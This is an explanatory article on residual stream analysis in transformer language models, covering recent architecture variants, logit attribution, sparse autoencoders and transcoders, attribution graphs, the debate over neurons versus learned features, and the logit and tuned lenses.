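# Residual Stream Analysis in Transformers: Explaining Predictions, Finding World Representations and Editing Knowledge

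## What is the residual stream?

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that take in text and give a score to every possible next piece of it. For each piece of the text so far, a transformer keeps a vector, which is a list of thousands of numbers. Its layers change that vector only by adding other vectors to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Because it is a total, researchers can ask how much each part of the network contributed to it, read it after any layer, or alter it and see how the output changes. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

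### From a prompt to a prediction

A decoder-only transformer generates text from left to right, and each position draws only on itself and the positions before it. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a tokenizer first cuts the text into five tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The embedding matrix holds one vector for each vocabulary entry, and looking up the five tokens gives five vectors, which are the residual stream before the first layer. Older models also add a vector for each token's position. Most recent ones supply position inside the attention computation instead (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). Before the first layer, the vector for "is" contains no information about France.

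Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. A head scores the current position against itself and every earlier position, then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It uses these weights to average the information it extracts from those positions, and projects the result back to the full width of the stream. If a prompt mentions France and ends in "is", a head at "is" might put most of its weight on "France" and so copy information about France to the end of the prompt.

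The second part is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network), which processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons, and passes these through a non-linear function. It then multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the stream's width. This output is added to the stream, just as the first part's output is. Many recent models replace the single MLP with a mixture of experts, a set of MLPs of which only a few run for each token.

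The vector that a component adds is its write. If xₗ is the stream at one position on entering layer l, aₗ the write of the attention heads and mₗ the write of the MLP, then

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + aₗ + mₗ

The MLP runs second, so its input is xₗ + aₗ. Applying the rule again and again through a model of n layers gives the unrolled form:

xₙ = x₀ + (a₀ + m₀) + (a₁ + m₁) + … + (aₙ₋₁ + mₙ₋₁)

So the final vector is the token's embedding plus everything the components have written at that position. The unembedding matrix turns the final vector at "is" into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A competent model gives "Paris" the highest probability. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding the results, so each write makes its own contribution to the logit of "Paris", though a rescaling step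 called normalisation makes these contributions harder to calculate.

The unrolled sum shows which writes made up the final vector on one particular run, but it does not imply that the parts work independently. Although the sum is linear in the writes, each write is a non-linear function of everything that came before it, so removing a₃ may also change m₃, a₄ and every later write.

The first term, x₀, is the simplest to interpret. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) considers a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. This model has access only to the current token, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow it, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A full model has the same direct path, and x₀ is its contribution. For the France prompt, x₀ contributes whatever tends to follow the word "is",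 and the rest of the prediction has to come from the layers.

The attention write splits further. Textbooks usually describe a layer's heads as a unit: the model strings the heads' results r¹, r², … together into one long vector and multiplies that by an output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can cut the output matrix into blocks, W¹, W², …, one for each head, and that the product is then exactly

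aₗ = W¹r¹ + W²r² + …

All heads in a layer read the same xₗ, and none uses another's output, so their outputs are separate terms in the sum. GPT-3, with 96 layers of 96 heads, has 9,216 head writes at each position, plus 96 MLP writes and the embedding. Each MLP write can also be split by neuron, since each neuron adds a fixed vector scaled by its activation.

### A channel between layers

Elhage and colleagues think of the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, but carries whatever one layer passes to another at the same position. This is more than a metaphor because layers both read from and write to the stream linearly, by matrix multiplication (again leaving normalisation aside).

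Suppose an early layer computes a result s and writes Ws into the stream, and a later layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix R. The early layer then contributes RWs directly to the later layer's input. The product RW behaves like a weight matrix connecting the two layers, although the model stores no such matrix. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. One can compute them for any pair of layers without running the model. If RW is close to zero, the early layer's write has almost no direct effect on the later layer.

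Layers can also affect later layers indirectly, through the layers between them, and information can meet interference on the way. Information stays in the stream until something removes it, which does seem to happen. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, so they write the negative of what they read. They saw a similar pattern in some attention heads that mostly attend to their own position. They call this "memory management" and note that the deletion may be conditional. Their detailed results come from models with at most two layers and no MLPs, because MLPs had proved much harder to understand.

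A model may need to clear space in the residual stream because its MLP neurons far outnumber the stream's dimensions. A single attention head works with few dimensions, often 64 or 128, so many heads can write to a stream of several thousand dimensions without overlapping. The token embeddings and the unembedding have also been found to lie mostly in a small fraction of the dimensions in large models. But an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the 25 earlier layers therefore have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the 25 later layers. All the information passing between them has to fit in one vector.

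The residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that the architecture gives no reason for any single coordinate to stand for anything in particular. If we rotate the whole space by a matrix Q, replacing each writing matrix W with QW and each reading matrix R with RQ⁻¹, every product RW stays the same, because RQ⁻¹QW = RW. The coordinates of the stream now hold different numbers, but the model's behaviour does not change. Quirks of training can still make certain coordinates stand out. MLP neurons do have a privileged basis, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change the result.

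### Directions and superposition

Single coordinates need not mean anything, so researchers usually look for directions instead. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in the stream, and the further the stream vector extends along this direction, the more strongly the concept is present. The dot product of the stream vector with a unit vector in that direction measures how far it extends.

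The hypothesis that concepts lie along directions fits the architecture well. Reading matrices compute dot products, so every later layer can read a concept stored along a direction in a single step. A concept stored in a curved arrangement would need non-linear processing first. But the architecture doesn't require concepts to be stored along directions, because MLPs do non-linear processing and could unpack other encodings. The network's design makes the stream a sum, but the hypothesis is a conjecture about what training produces, and it could hold for some concepts and fail for others. Barez and colleagues list it among the core hypotheses of the field.

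They list superposition next to it. Zhang and colleagues describe superposition as a network representing more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. The same idea would explain how the stream fits so much information into so few dimensions. Two dimensions are enough to show the drawback. At most two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other, but three can fit if they are 120 degrees apart. Let a, b and c be vectors of length one in those three directions. The dot product of any two is −½.

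| Concepts present | Resulting vector | Reading along a | Reading along b | Reading along c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| a and b | (0.5, 0.87) | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| a, b and c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one concept is present, a later layer that discards negative values gets a perfect reading. When two are present, each appears at half strength, so the reading along a is the same whether a and b are both fully present or a alone is half present. When all three are present, their vectors cancel out. Superposition therefore works well only when few of the competing concepts occur together.

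Fitting in more directions than there are dimensions causes much less interference in a high-dimensional space. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have a dot product of about 1/64 in size, compared with ½ for the three spokes, and there is room for far more than 4,096 such directions. The interference between any one pair is small, but it adds up when many concepts are active at once, so a reading along one direction will usually contain a little of many others.

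### Models that change the sum

The residual connection, the "xₗ +" in the update rule, is older than the transformer and was invented to help with training. Elhage and colleagues trace it to highway networks and LSTMs from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group, and then to residual networks (ResNets), which became standard for recognising images. A highway network mixes a layer's input h with its output f(h) through a learned gate g between 0 and 1, giving (1 − g)h + g·f(h). A ResNet drops the gate and adds the two, giving h + f(h). During training, a correction signal travels backwards from the output through every layer, and plain addition always leaves one route along which the signal arrives unaltered. ResNets still apply non-linear functions to the stream itself, whereas in a transformer the stream stays linear throughout.

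The residual stream is a plain sum only in transformers that normalise just the copy of the stream each layer reads, an arrangement called PreNorm. The original 2017 transformer normalised the stream itself after each addition, which rescaled all earlier writes. PreNorm has since become standard, and GPT-3, the Llama models and DeepSeek-V3 all fit the plain sum, but several large open-weight models released in 2026 do not.

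One family of changes widens the stream. Hyper-connections, which a group led by Zhu introduced in 2024, keep several parallel streams for each token, usually four. With X for the stack of streams and F for an attention or MLP part, the rule becomes

Xₗ₊₁ = BₗXₗ + CₗF(AₗXₗ)

Aₗ combines the streams into one vector of normal width as input to F, Cₗ distributes F's output over the streams, and Bₗ mixes the streams with one another. When the recurrence is expanded, the result is still a sum of writes, but every later B multiplies each write. Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) found in *mHC* that, in a 27-billion-parameter model, the accumulated product could amplify a signal up to 3,000 times, and training became unstable. Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires each B to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that each sum to one. Mixing can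 then redistribute the contents of the streams without amplifying them.

Since the columns of B add up to one, mixing doesn't change the total over the four streams. The total changes only when a component writes, so it follows the old update rule with a weight on each write. However, components read their own blends of the streams rather than the total, and the model computes the coefficients afresh for each token. Raschka explains in a guide to the architecture that a separate learned step merges the four streams into one before the unembedding. One can still divide the final vector exactly among the writes on a given run, but this requires recording all the coefficients and carrying each write through the later mixing.

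*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examines 86 attention and MLP sites in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and reports "near-identity mixing", meaning that the B matrices leave each stream almost unchanged. That would keep the description of the residual stream fairly simple, although small departures from identity can compound over 86 steps.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) confirms that both V4-Pro and V4-Flash use mHC. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a faster variant for that model, which keeps the four streams but computes the blending weights one step earlier. According to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash also uses mHC with four streams.

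Xie and colleagues at DeepSeek got most of their improvement from the mixing matrix B. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that B brings no significant gain once the reading and writing steps are expressive enough. The Qwen design drops B, so each stream accumulates writes by plain addition again. The reading step becomes more complex, because a gate that depends on the data scales every coordinate separately. Fixed virtual weights therefore no longer describe what a layer reads.

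Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, took a different course. Its report *Attention Residuals* (2026) starts from a drawback of the plain sum: every write enters with weight one, the vector grows with depth, and later layers have to produce ever larger writes to make a difference. Attention residuals replace the fixed weights with learned ones. If v₀ is the embedding and v₁, v₂, … are the writes so far, the input to part l is

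hₗ = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + αₗ₋₁vₗ₋₁

For each part l, the weights α add up to one. The model computes them by comparing a vector learned for part l with a normalised copy of each earlier write, so they vary with both the part and the token. Storing every write takes a lot of memory at scale, so the practical version groups the layers into about eight blocks, adds up the writes within each block without weights, and applies the learned weights only between blocks. In Moonshot's experiments, this version matched the loss of an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much compute.

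This departs further from the plain sum than mHC does. The last vector before the unembedding is still a weighted sum of writes, so one can still split it into those writes. But there is no longer a single "stream at layer 40", because each part receives its own mixture. To read or replace the stream partway through, one has to specify which of these vectors to use. A write can also go nearly unused for twenty layers and then return at a high weight, whereas in an ordinary stream a write cannot return once a later layer has cancelled it.

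Moonshot's product site (Kimi, 2026) lists attention residuals as one of the two foundations of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a second model with attention residuals, which uses the block version. Raschka notes in *Attention Residuals* that the released weights of the smaller Kimi Linear, sometimes counted as a third, use ordinary addition; Moonshot trained the attention-residual version separately, for comparison. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* lists new attention in 24 of the 93 layers of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November 2026, and mentions no change to the residual path.

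## How is a prediction divided among the parts of the model?

Direct logit attribution splits a token's logit into the amounts that each write to the residual stream contributes directly. Each amount is the dot product of the vector that a component wrote at the last position of the prompt and the token's unembedding vector, which is the token's column in the unembedding matrix. The result for a single token is hard to interpret alone because, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), logits have no absolute scale, and adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged.

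Researchers therefore usually divide the difference between two tokens' logits among the model's parts. If u₁ and u₂ are the tokens' unembedding vectors and d = u₁ − u₂, then a part that adds the vector c to the residual stream contributes c·d to this difference. The difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the first token's probability to the second's. In an example from *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023), GPT-2 Small assigns a probability of 2.2% to "has" and 0.1% to "have" after "A report about the Impressionists", a logit difference of 3.1.

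The second token determines what the attribution explains. Comparing "has" with "have" isolates the choice between singular and plural, whereas comparing "has" with "banana" would mostly measure whether a verb fits there at all. When there is no obvious second token, one can compare with the whole vocabulary. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) does this by subtracting the average of all unembedding vectors.

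### Normalisation and a worked example

The model normalises the final stream before it reaches the unembedding. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each of them, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each coordinate. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and many later models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. One can fold the subtraction and the learned scale into the unembedding matrix, because both are linear. The division is not linear, since the divisor depends on the whole vector. Direct logit attribution gets round this by taking the divisor r from the actual run and holding it fixed:

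contribution of c = c·d / r

Consider a model with a three-dimensional stream, three writes and the logit-difference direction d = (1, 1, −1).

| Write | Vector | Dot product with d | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.46 |
| Attention | (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 0.93 |
| MLP | (1, 1, −1) | 3 | 1.39 |
| Total | (2, 3, −1) | 6 | 2.78 |

The squares of the total's coordinates add up to 14, so the root mean square is √(14/3), or about 2.16. Dividing the dot products by this number gives the last column. The first token leads the second by 2.78, which makes it about 16 times as probable.

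If we delete the attention write and keep the MLP write unchanged, the final vector becomes (2, 1, −1), and its dot product with d is 4. With the old divisor, the total would be 1.85, which is 0.93 less than before. But the model recomputes the divisor as √2, or about 1.41, so the total is 2.83. Deleting the attention write therefore increases the first token's lead, even though attention's contribution was positive.

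This happens because the deletion cuts the dot product by 33% and the divisor by 35%. Normalisation removes the length of the final vector, so the lead depends only on the angle between that vector and d. The attention write points partly along d, but more to the side. The final vector lies 22 degrees from d with the write and 19 degrees without it. Halving the write would help the first token even more than deleting it, giving a total of 2.89.

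The write's correct share of the 2.78 is therefore 0.93, but deleting the write would change the 2.78 by a different amount. In a real model, each write is one of hundreds, so deleting one usually changes the divisor much less than it does here. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* still calls the frozen divisor an imperfect approximation. To avoid it, the paper fine-tunes the GPT-2 models, up to the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, until they work without LayerNorm. These models have no divisor to freeze, and a write's contribution is exactly its direct effect on the logits.

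The length of the stream also matters at every layer before the last. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that in most of the models tested, the length grows exponentially over long stretches of layers. It grows even faster in the smallest GPT-2 models, but sometimes falls in some models from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. At a growth rate of 5% per layer, a write of fixed length would lose half its share of the stream about every 14 layers. Late writes have to be longer to have any influence, so they tend to dominate a table of direct contributions.

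That length is spread unevenly over the coordinates. In many large models, a few fixed coordinates hold values hundreds or thousands of times the usual size, mostly at the first token. Researchers call these values massive activations. If one coordinate out of 4,096 has the value 1,000 and all others have size 1, the root mean square is 15.7 instead of 1, so this coordinate alone shrinks every other reading about sixteenfold. The coordinate may contribute nothing directly to the logit difference, and then an attribution that treats the divisor as fixed will not reveal it. Massive activations usually appear in early layers and shrink again in the last ones, so they distort readings taken partway through a model more than they distort the final attribution.

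### From layers to heads and neurons

An MLP's contribution can be split further among its neurons, because each neuron writes a fixed vector multiplied by its activation. The MLP write in the example, (1, 1, −1), could come from one neuron with activation 2 and output vector (1, 0, −1) and another with activation 1 and output vector (−1, 1, 1). The first contributes 1.85 to the lead and the second −0.46, which add up to the MLP's 1.39. Both splits are exact, but only the split by neuron shows that the neurons have opposite effects on the lead.

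We can also divide an attention head's contribution among the positions it reads from, because its output is a weighted sum over those positions. In the "has" example, this would show how much of a head's contribution came from the position of "report" and how much came from the position of "Impressionists".

In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that an MLP neuron works like an entry in a key-value memory, and the 2024 primer by Ferrando and colleagues adopts this account. The neuron's input weights are the key, which the neuron compares with the stream by a dot product. Its output weights are the value, the vector it adds to the stream when the key matches. For example, a neuron might have a key that matches text about cooking and a value that raises the logits of words for ingredients. Multiplying a neuron's value by the unembedding shows which tokens the neuron favours, without running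 the model. In a 2022 follow-up, Geva's group found that a value often promotes words with related meanings.

Chen and colleagues extend the comparison to attention, where the softmax weights select among values from other positions. Unlike an MLP, whose keys and values are part of the model's weights, a head computes its keys and values from each prompt.

Most current models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron has two keys. The neuron compares the stream with both, passes one result through a non-linear function, and multiplies the function's output by the other result. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) writes the MLP's output as a sum over neurons, as before, so the division of the logit stays exact. However, the product can be positive or negative, so a neuron may respond to one kind of text with positive values and to another with negative ones.

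A prediction divided among neurons is hard to interpret, partly because there are so many neurons (307,200 in GPT-2 XL) and partly because many seem to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron fires for both legal language and Korean text, knowing that it contributed 0.4 to a prediction explains little. The usual explanation is superposition, which led much of the field to replace neurons with units that a second network learns.

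### Learned features and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions for one kind of vector, such as the stream after a given layer. For an input x it computes a long list of feature activations,

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + e)

where E is a learned matrix, b and e are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds the input from the dictionary directions v₁, v₂, …:

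x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b

Training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and heavy use of features, so only a few feature activations are nonzero for any one input. Researchers hope that each active feature represents a single concept. Direct logit attribution works on features as it does on neurons, because each term fᵢvᵢ is a vector in the sum. The part of the original vector that the features fail to reconstruct is an error vector with no interpretation.

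A sparse autoencoder describes a vector but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder has a similar design but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can take the MLP's place. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A concept that many layers carry forward then needs one feature instead of one per layer. They trained these transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million features.

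Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". The replacement for the 18-layer model made the same top prediction as the original on half of the test prompts. These were prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the score.

A replacement model that differs from the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. So for each prompt, the researchers add back the exact error at every layer and position as a constant, and fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The result reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly. The construction guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the features follow the same steps as the neurons they replace.

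With everything else frozen, each feature's input before its threshold is a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error vectors. An attribution graph records each contribution as an edge. The weight of an edge from one feature to another is the source feature's activation times a fixed number, which measures how strongly the source's output vectors align with the target's input weights along all the linear paths between them. Direct logit attribution splits the final logit in the same way, and an attribution graph extends this to the input of every feature that leads to the logit.

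In their graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "calc: 36+59=", features at the two numbers represent the last digit, the exact number or the approximate size. On one path, a feature responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths add the approximate sizes and promote sums near 92. Features for a sum of 95 receive both signals, and the model answers "95".

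The linear sums also explain why the model needs the intermediate feature for 6 and 9. Suppose a single feature detected a sum of 5 directly from the two operands, each of which adds its own amount to the feature's input. The inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 would have the same total as the inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. If the first two inputs are both above zero, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the feature would also fire for a sum of 4 or 6. The network therefore has to detect particular combinations of operands first.

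Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of features in the original model to the negative of their usual values. Suppressing the last digit 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 while keeping the approximate size. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. So the two paths behaved separately, as the graph implies, but the graph did not predict every digit.

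The graph leaves several parts of the computation unexplained. Error vectors count as sources, but no edges lead into them, so a path traced backwards ends when it reaches one. To make a graph readable, Ameisen and colleagues remove about nine nodes in ten, which reduces the behaviour explained by roughly 20% and can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Frozen attention is the most serious gap, because the graph shows what a head moved from one position to another but not why the head attended to that position. When finding the right position is the hard part of a prompt, the graph omits that step. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how researchers at Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere have since replicated and extended the method.

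### Neurons or learned features?

Training a large transcoder takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues consider the clearer circuits worth that compute, but say that raw neurons can also produce useful graphs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether the learned features give smaller circuits at all.

They tested this on grammatical agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts such as "The parents", where "are" should get a higher logit than "is". They ranked the units of each kind by attribution, kept the top ones, set the rest to their average values and measured how much of the original logit difference remained. They also ran the reverse test, setting the top units to their averages instead, which should remove the difference.

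Counting the activations before the MLP's output matrix as neurons made circuits about 100 times smaller than counting the coordinates of the MLP's output, as earlier comparisons had done. That output is already in the space of the residual stream, where single coordinates have no special status. A better way of estimating each unit's contribution closed most of the remaining gap to sparse autoencoders, and about 200 neurons then passed both tests almost perfectly.

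Neurons also have the advantage of leaving no reconstruction error. Learned features have other faults too, since one concept may split into several features, or a general feature may fail to fire where a more specific one has taken over its role.

Arora and colleagues also looked for the steps a model takes to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high attribution and picked out by hand 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, for concepts such as "Texas" and "say a capital", much like the groups found with a cross-layer transcoder in a different model. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. This is good evidence that neurons can serve as units of analysis, but the clear grouping depends on having selected fewer than one in ten of the neurons. Arora and colleagues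 list the size of the full circuits as a limitation.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign, which Cammarata calls a "pole", can have its own job. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

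Cammarata had helped to discover the best-known polysemantic neuron, which fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars in an image model called InceptionV1. The essay now describes it as a detector of V shapes. It attributes most other apparent mixtures to neurons that came to respond to related inputs during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy" and later to "do it yourself". Cammarata also reports that changing InceptionV1's architecture, while keeping its size and training data the same, made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none.

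Some readers compare the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI interpreted. On the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the two numbers are not directly comparable. The earlier one came from GPT-2 XL, with weaker tools and a different measure. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons from GPT-2 XL. Even in that comparison, both the tools and the criteria changed. The essay itself warns that the share depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one accepts as "one thing".

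Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay accepts too much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he called the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture, and that he considers several of its examples still polysemantic. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that a label may describe most of what a neuron does and still miss what it does in combination with others. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to rule out dangerous behaviour.

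The dispute also conflates polysemanticity, an observation about single neurons, with superposition, a hypothesis about the whole network. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. Even if every neuron had exactly one function, the neurons' output vectors would still have to overlap in the residual stream, because it has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. Single-function neurons would make it easier to label what each neuron writes to the stream, but they would not make the stream easy to interpret.

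Arora and colleagues' result is firmer than Cammarata's because it rests on measured effects on the output, though mostly for one grammatical task. It justifies trying neurons before training a dictionary. Cammarata's percentages are preliminary, and a technical companion paper was still to come when the essay appeared. The percentages concern whether a person can name what a neuron responds to, which is easier than predicting what the network will do.

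### Contributions that pass through later layers

Direct logit attribution covers only the last step of the computation, whatever units the prediction is divided among. Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that researchers read too much into the fact that the stream is a sum. If one adds a vector v to the stream at layer 10, the vector at layer 30 is not simply the old one plus v, because the layers in between also change what they write. Elhage and colleagues called the stream's structure deeply linear. Hewitt replies that any network's final vector is a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, even without residual connections, if the last layer has weight one and the rest have weight zero.

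Hewitt accepts one kind of linearity, between the last layer and the logits, and direct logit attribution relies on that kind. The attribution therefore still divides the logits correctly among the writes, but Hewitt's objection undermines any inference from a write's share to what would happen without that write. That inference needs experimental support, as does the belief that adding vectors to the stream steers a model in predictable ways.

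Measuring only direct effects misrepresents early layers the most. A head in layer 2 may find the subject of a sentence and pass it to later heads that determine the verb. The head's output may be nearly perpendicular to the difference between the unembedding vectors of "has" and "have", so that its direct contribution is close to zero. Direct effects can also overstate an early layer's importance when a later component erases what it wrote. The table then lists a large positive and a large negative contribution, although neither affects the answer.

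ALTI-Logit (Ferrando et al., 2023) tries to trace contributions back to the words of the prompt. It first divides each attention layer's contribution among the positions that the layer read from. By then each position mixes information from several words, so the method estimates each word's share and divides the position's contribution accordingly. In the paper's example, two positions contribute 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". If the word "upon" makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second, it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

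ALTI-Logit attributes the model's preference for "has" over "have" to "report", the word that determines the verb form. Two gradient-based methods and one that removes a word at a time did not identify "report", and they disagreed with one another. Across several datasets of grammatical contrasts, ALTI-Logit ranked the decisive word higher than these methods, and its advantage was clearest when that word was far from the prediction.

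The test assumes that the model relies on the word that determines the correct answer grammatically. Ferrando and colleagues excluded two sets of sentences in which another word, such as "many", also indicated the grammatical number. The mixing proportions are also estimates, based on how close each position's part is to the combined attention output. The method traces only attention's contributions to the logits, so it doesn't assign the MLPs' direct contributions to any word.

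Layer-wise Target Propagation, the method of Jantsch and colleagues, includes the MLPs by working in the opposite direction. Instead of following each write forward, it sends the token's unembedding vector backward. If tₗ₊₁ is the direction that raises the logit when one adds it after layer l, the corresponding direction before that layer is

tₗ = t′ + A(t′), where t′ = tₗ₊₁ + M(tₗ₊₁)

M carries the target back through the MLP, and A carries it back through the attention heads. Both use frozen activations and linear approximations of the non-linear steps. The dot product of a write with the target at the same depth then includes the write's direct effect and an estimate of its effect through later layers. If M and A are set to zero, the target never changes and the method reduces to direct logit attribution.

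One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every component. On long reading-comprehension prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, this took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 seconds for activation patching, which replaces components one at a time and reruns the model. On another task, the scores for the 1,024 attention heads had a correlation of 0.80 with the effects measured by patching, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. Jantsch and colleagues warn that the linear approximations may fail where components interact strongly. Because the method scores contributions to one logit rather than to a probability, it also misses components that make the correct token more likely by lowering the logits of other tokens.

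Methods of this kind have to divide credit for products by convention, because more than one division is mathematically valid. A gated neuron multiplies two readings of the stream, and setting either to zero removes the whole product, so giving each full credit would count the neuron's output twice. Layer-wise Target Propagation gives half to each, as do Arora and colleagues in their neuron circuits, while Chen and colleagues split a head's credit equally among three routes. Jantsch and colleagues tried different splits and found that attribution to words of the prompt worked best with 50–70% of the weight on the content that components pass along, while attribution to internal components worked best with only about 20%. They chose an even split as a compromise.

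Chen and colleagues also show how a large contribution can mislead. Their method, UNPACK, traces credit backward through a single run without changing anything in the model. They applied it to sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", for which earlier experiments had identified the heads that lead GPT-2 Small to predict "Alice". UNPACK found the expected connections between these heads in at least 95% of cases, but it also gave high credit to components in the first layer.

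To find out why, they compared these sentences with similar ones in which no name repeats, so the model has no repeated name to rule out. In the sentences without a repeated name, heads from the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the sources of credit 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while first-layer components appeared about as often as before. The first-layer components contribute to every prompt in much the same way, so their high scores are not evidence of a role specific to this task.

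## Which words can be read from the stream partway through the model?

Dividing a prediction among the model's parts explains the final vector, but not what the stream contains at earlier layers. To find out, researchers use a lens, which turns the stream vector after any layer into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. The main lenses differ in what they substitute for the layers that have not yet run.

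### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It treats the stream after layer l as if it were already final and applies the model's own last steps to it. With U for the unembedding matrix,

logit lens(xₗ) = U · norm(xₗ)

The final vector is xₗ plus all later writes, so the logit lens amounts to setting those writes to zero. In GPT-2, the resulting predictions approach the model's final answer fairly steadily from layer to layer.

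*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, applies the lens to Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Around layer 15, the top tokens are possible next words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. The prompt doesn't contain "spider", so the lens has found something the model inferred.

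The logit lens fails on many other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top token is often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo, little of the lens's output makes sense until late in the network.

The lens's readings are biased even where they look sensible. Averaged over a large body of text, an unbiased lens would give each token about the same probability as the model's final layer does. For GPT-Neo 2.7B, the two averages differ by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits. A change in the lens's top word from one layer to the next may therefore reflect the lens's bias rather than a step in the model's computation.

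Belrose and colleagues suggest two causes. First, what later layers add to the stream is not zero on average, so leaving it out removes a constant that the model may rely on. Second, the stream's coordinates drift with depth, and a few very large ones appear only at some layers. The unembedding fits the last layer's coordinates, so it can misread a vector from layer 10 even when that vector contains the relevant concept.

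### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects both faults by learning a small adjustment for each layer:

tuned lens(xₗ) = U · norm(Tₗxₗ + bₗ)

The vector bₗ supplies the average of the missing writes, and the matrix Tₗ translates the coordinates of layer l into those of the last layer. Belrose and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed and start with Tₗ as the identity matrix, which leaves the coordinates as they are. They then train Tₗ and bₗ to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The training target is the model's own output rather than the correct next word, so training doesn't reward the lens for predicting that word better than the model does.

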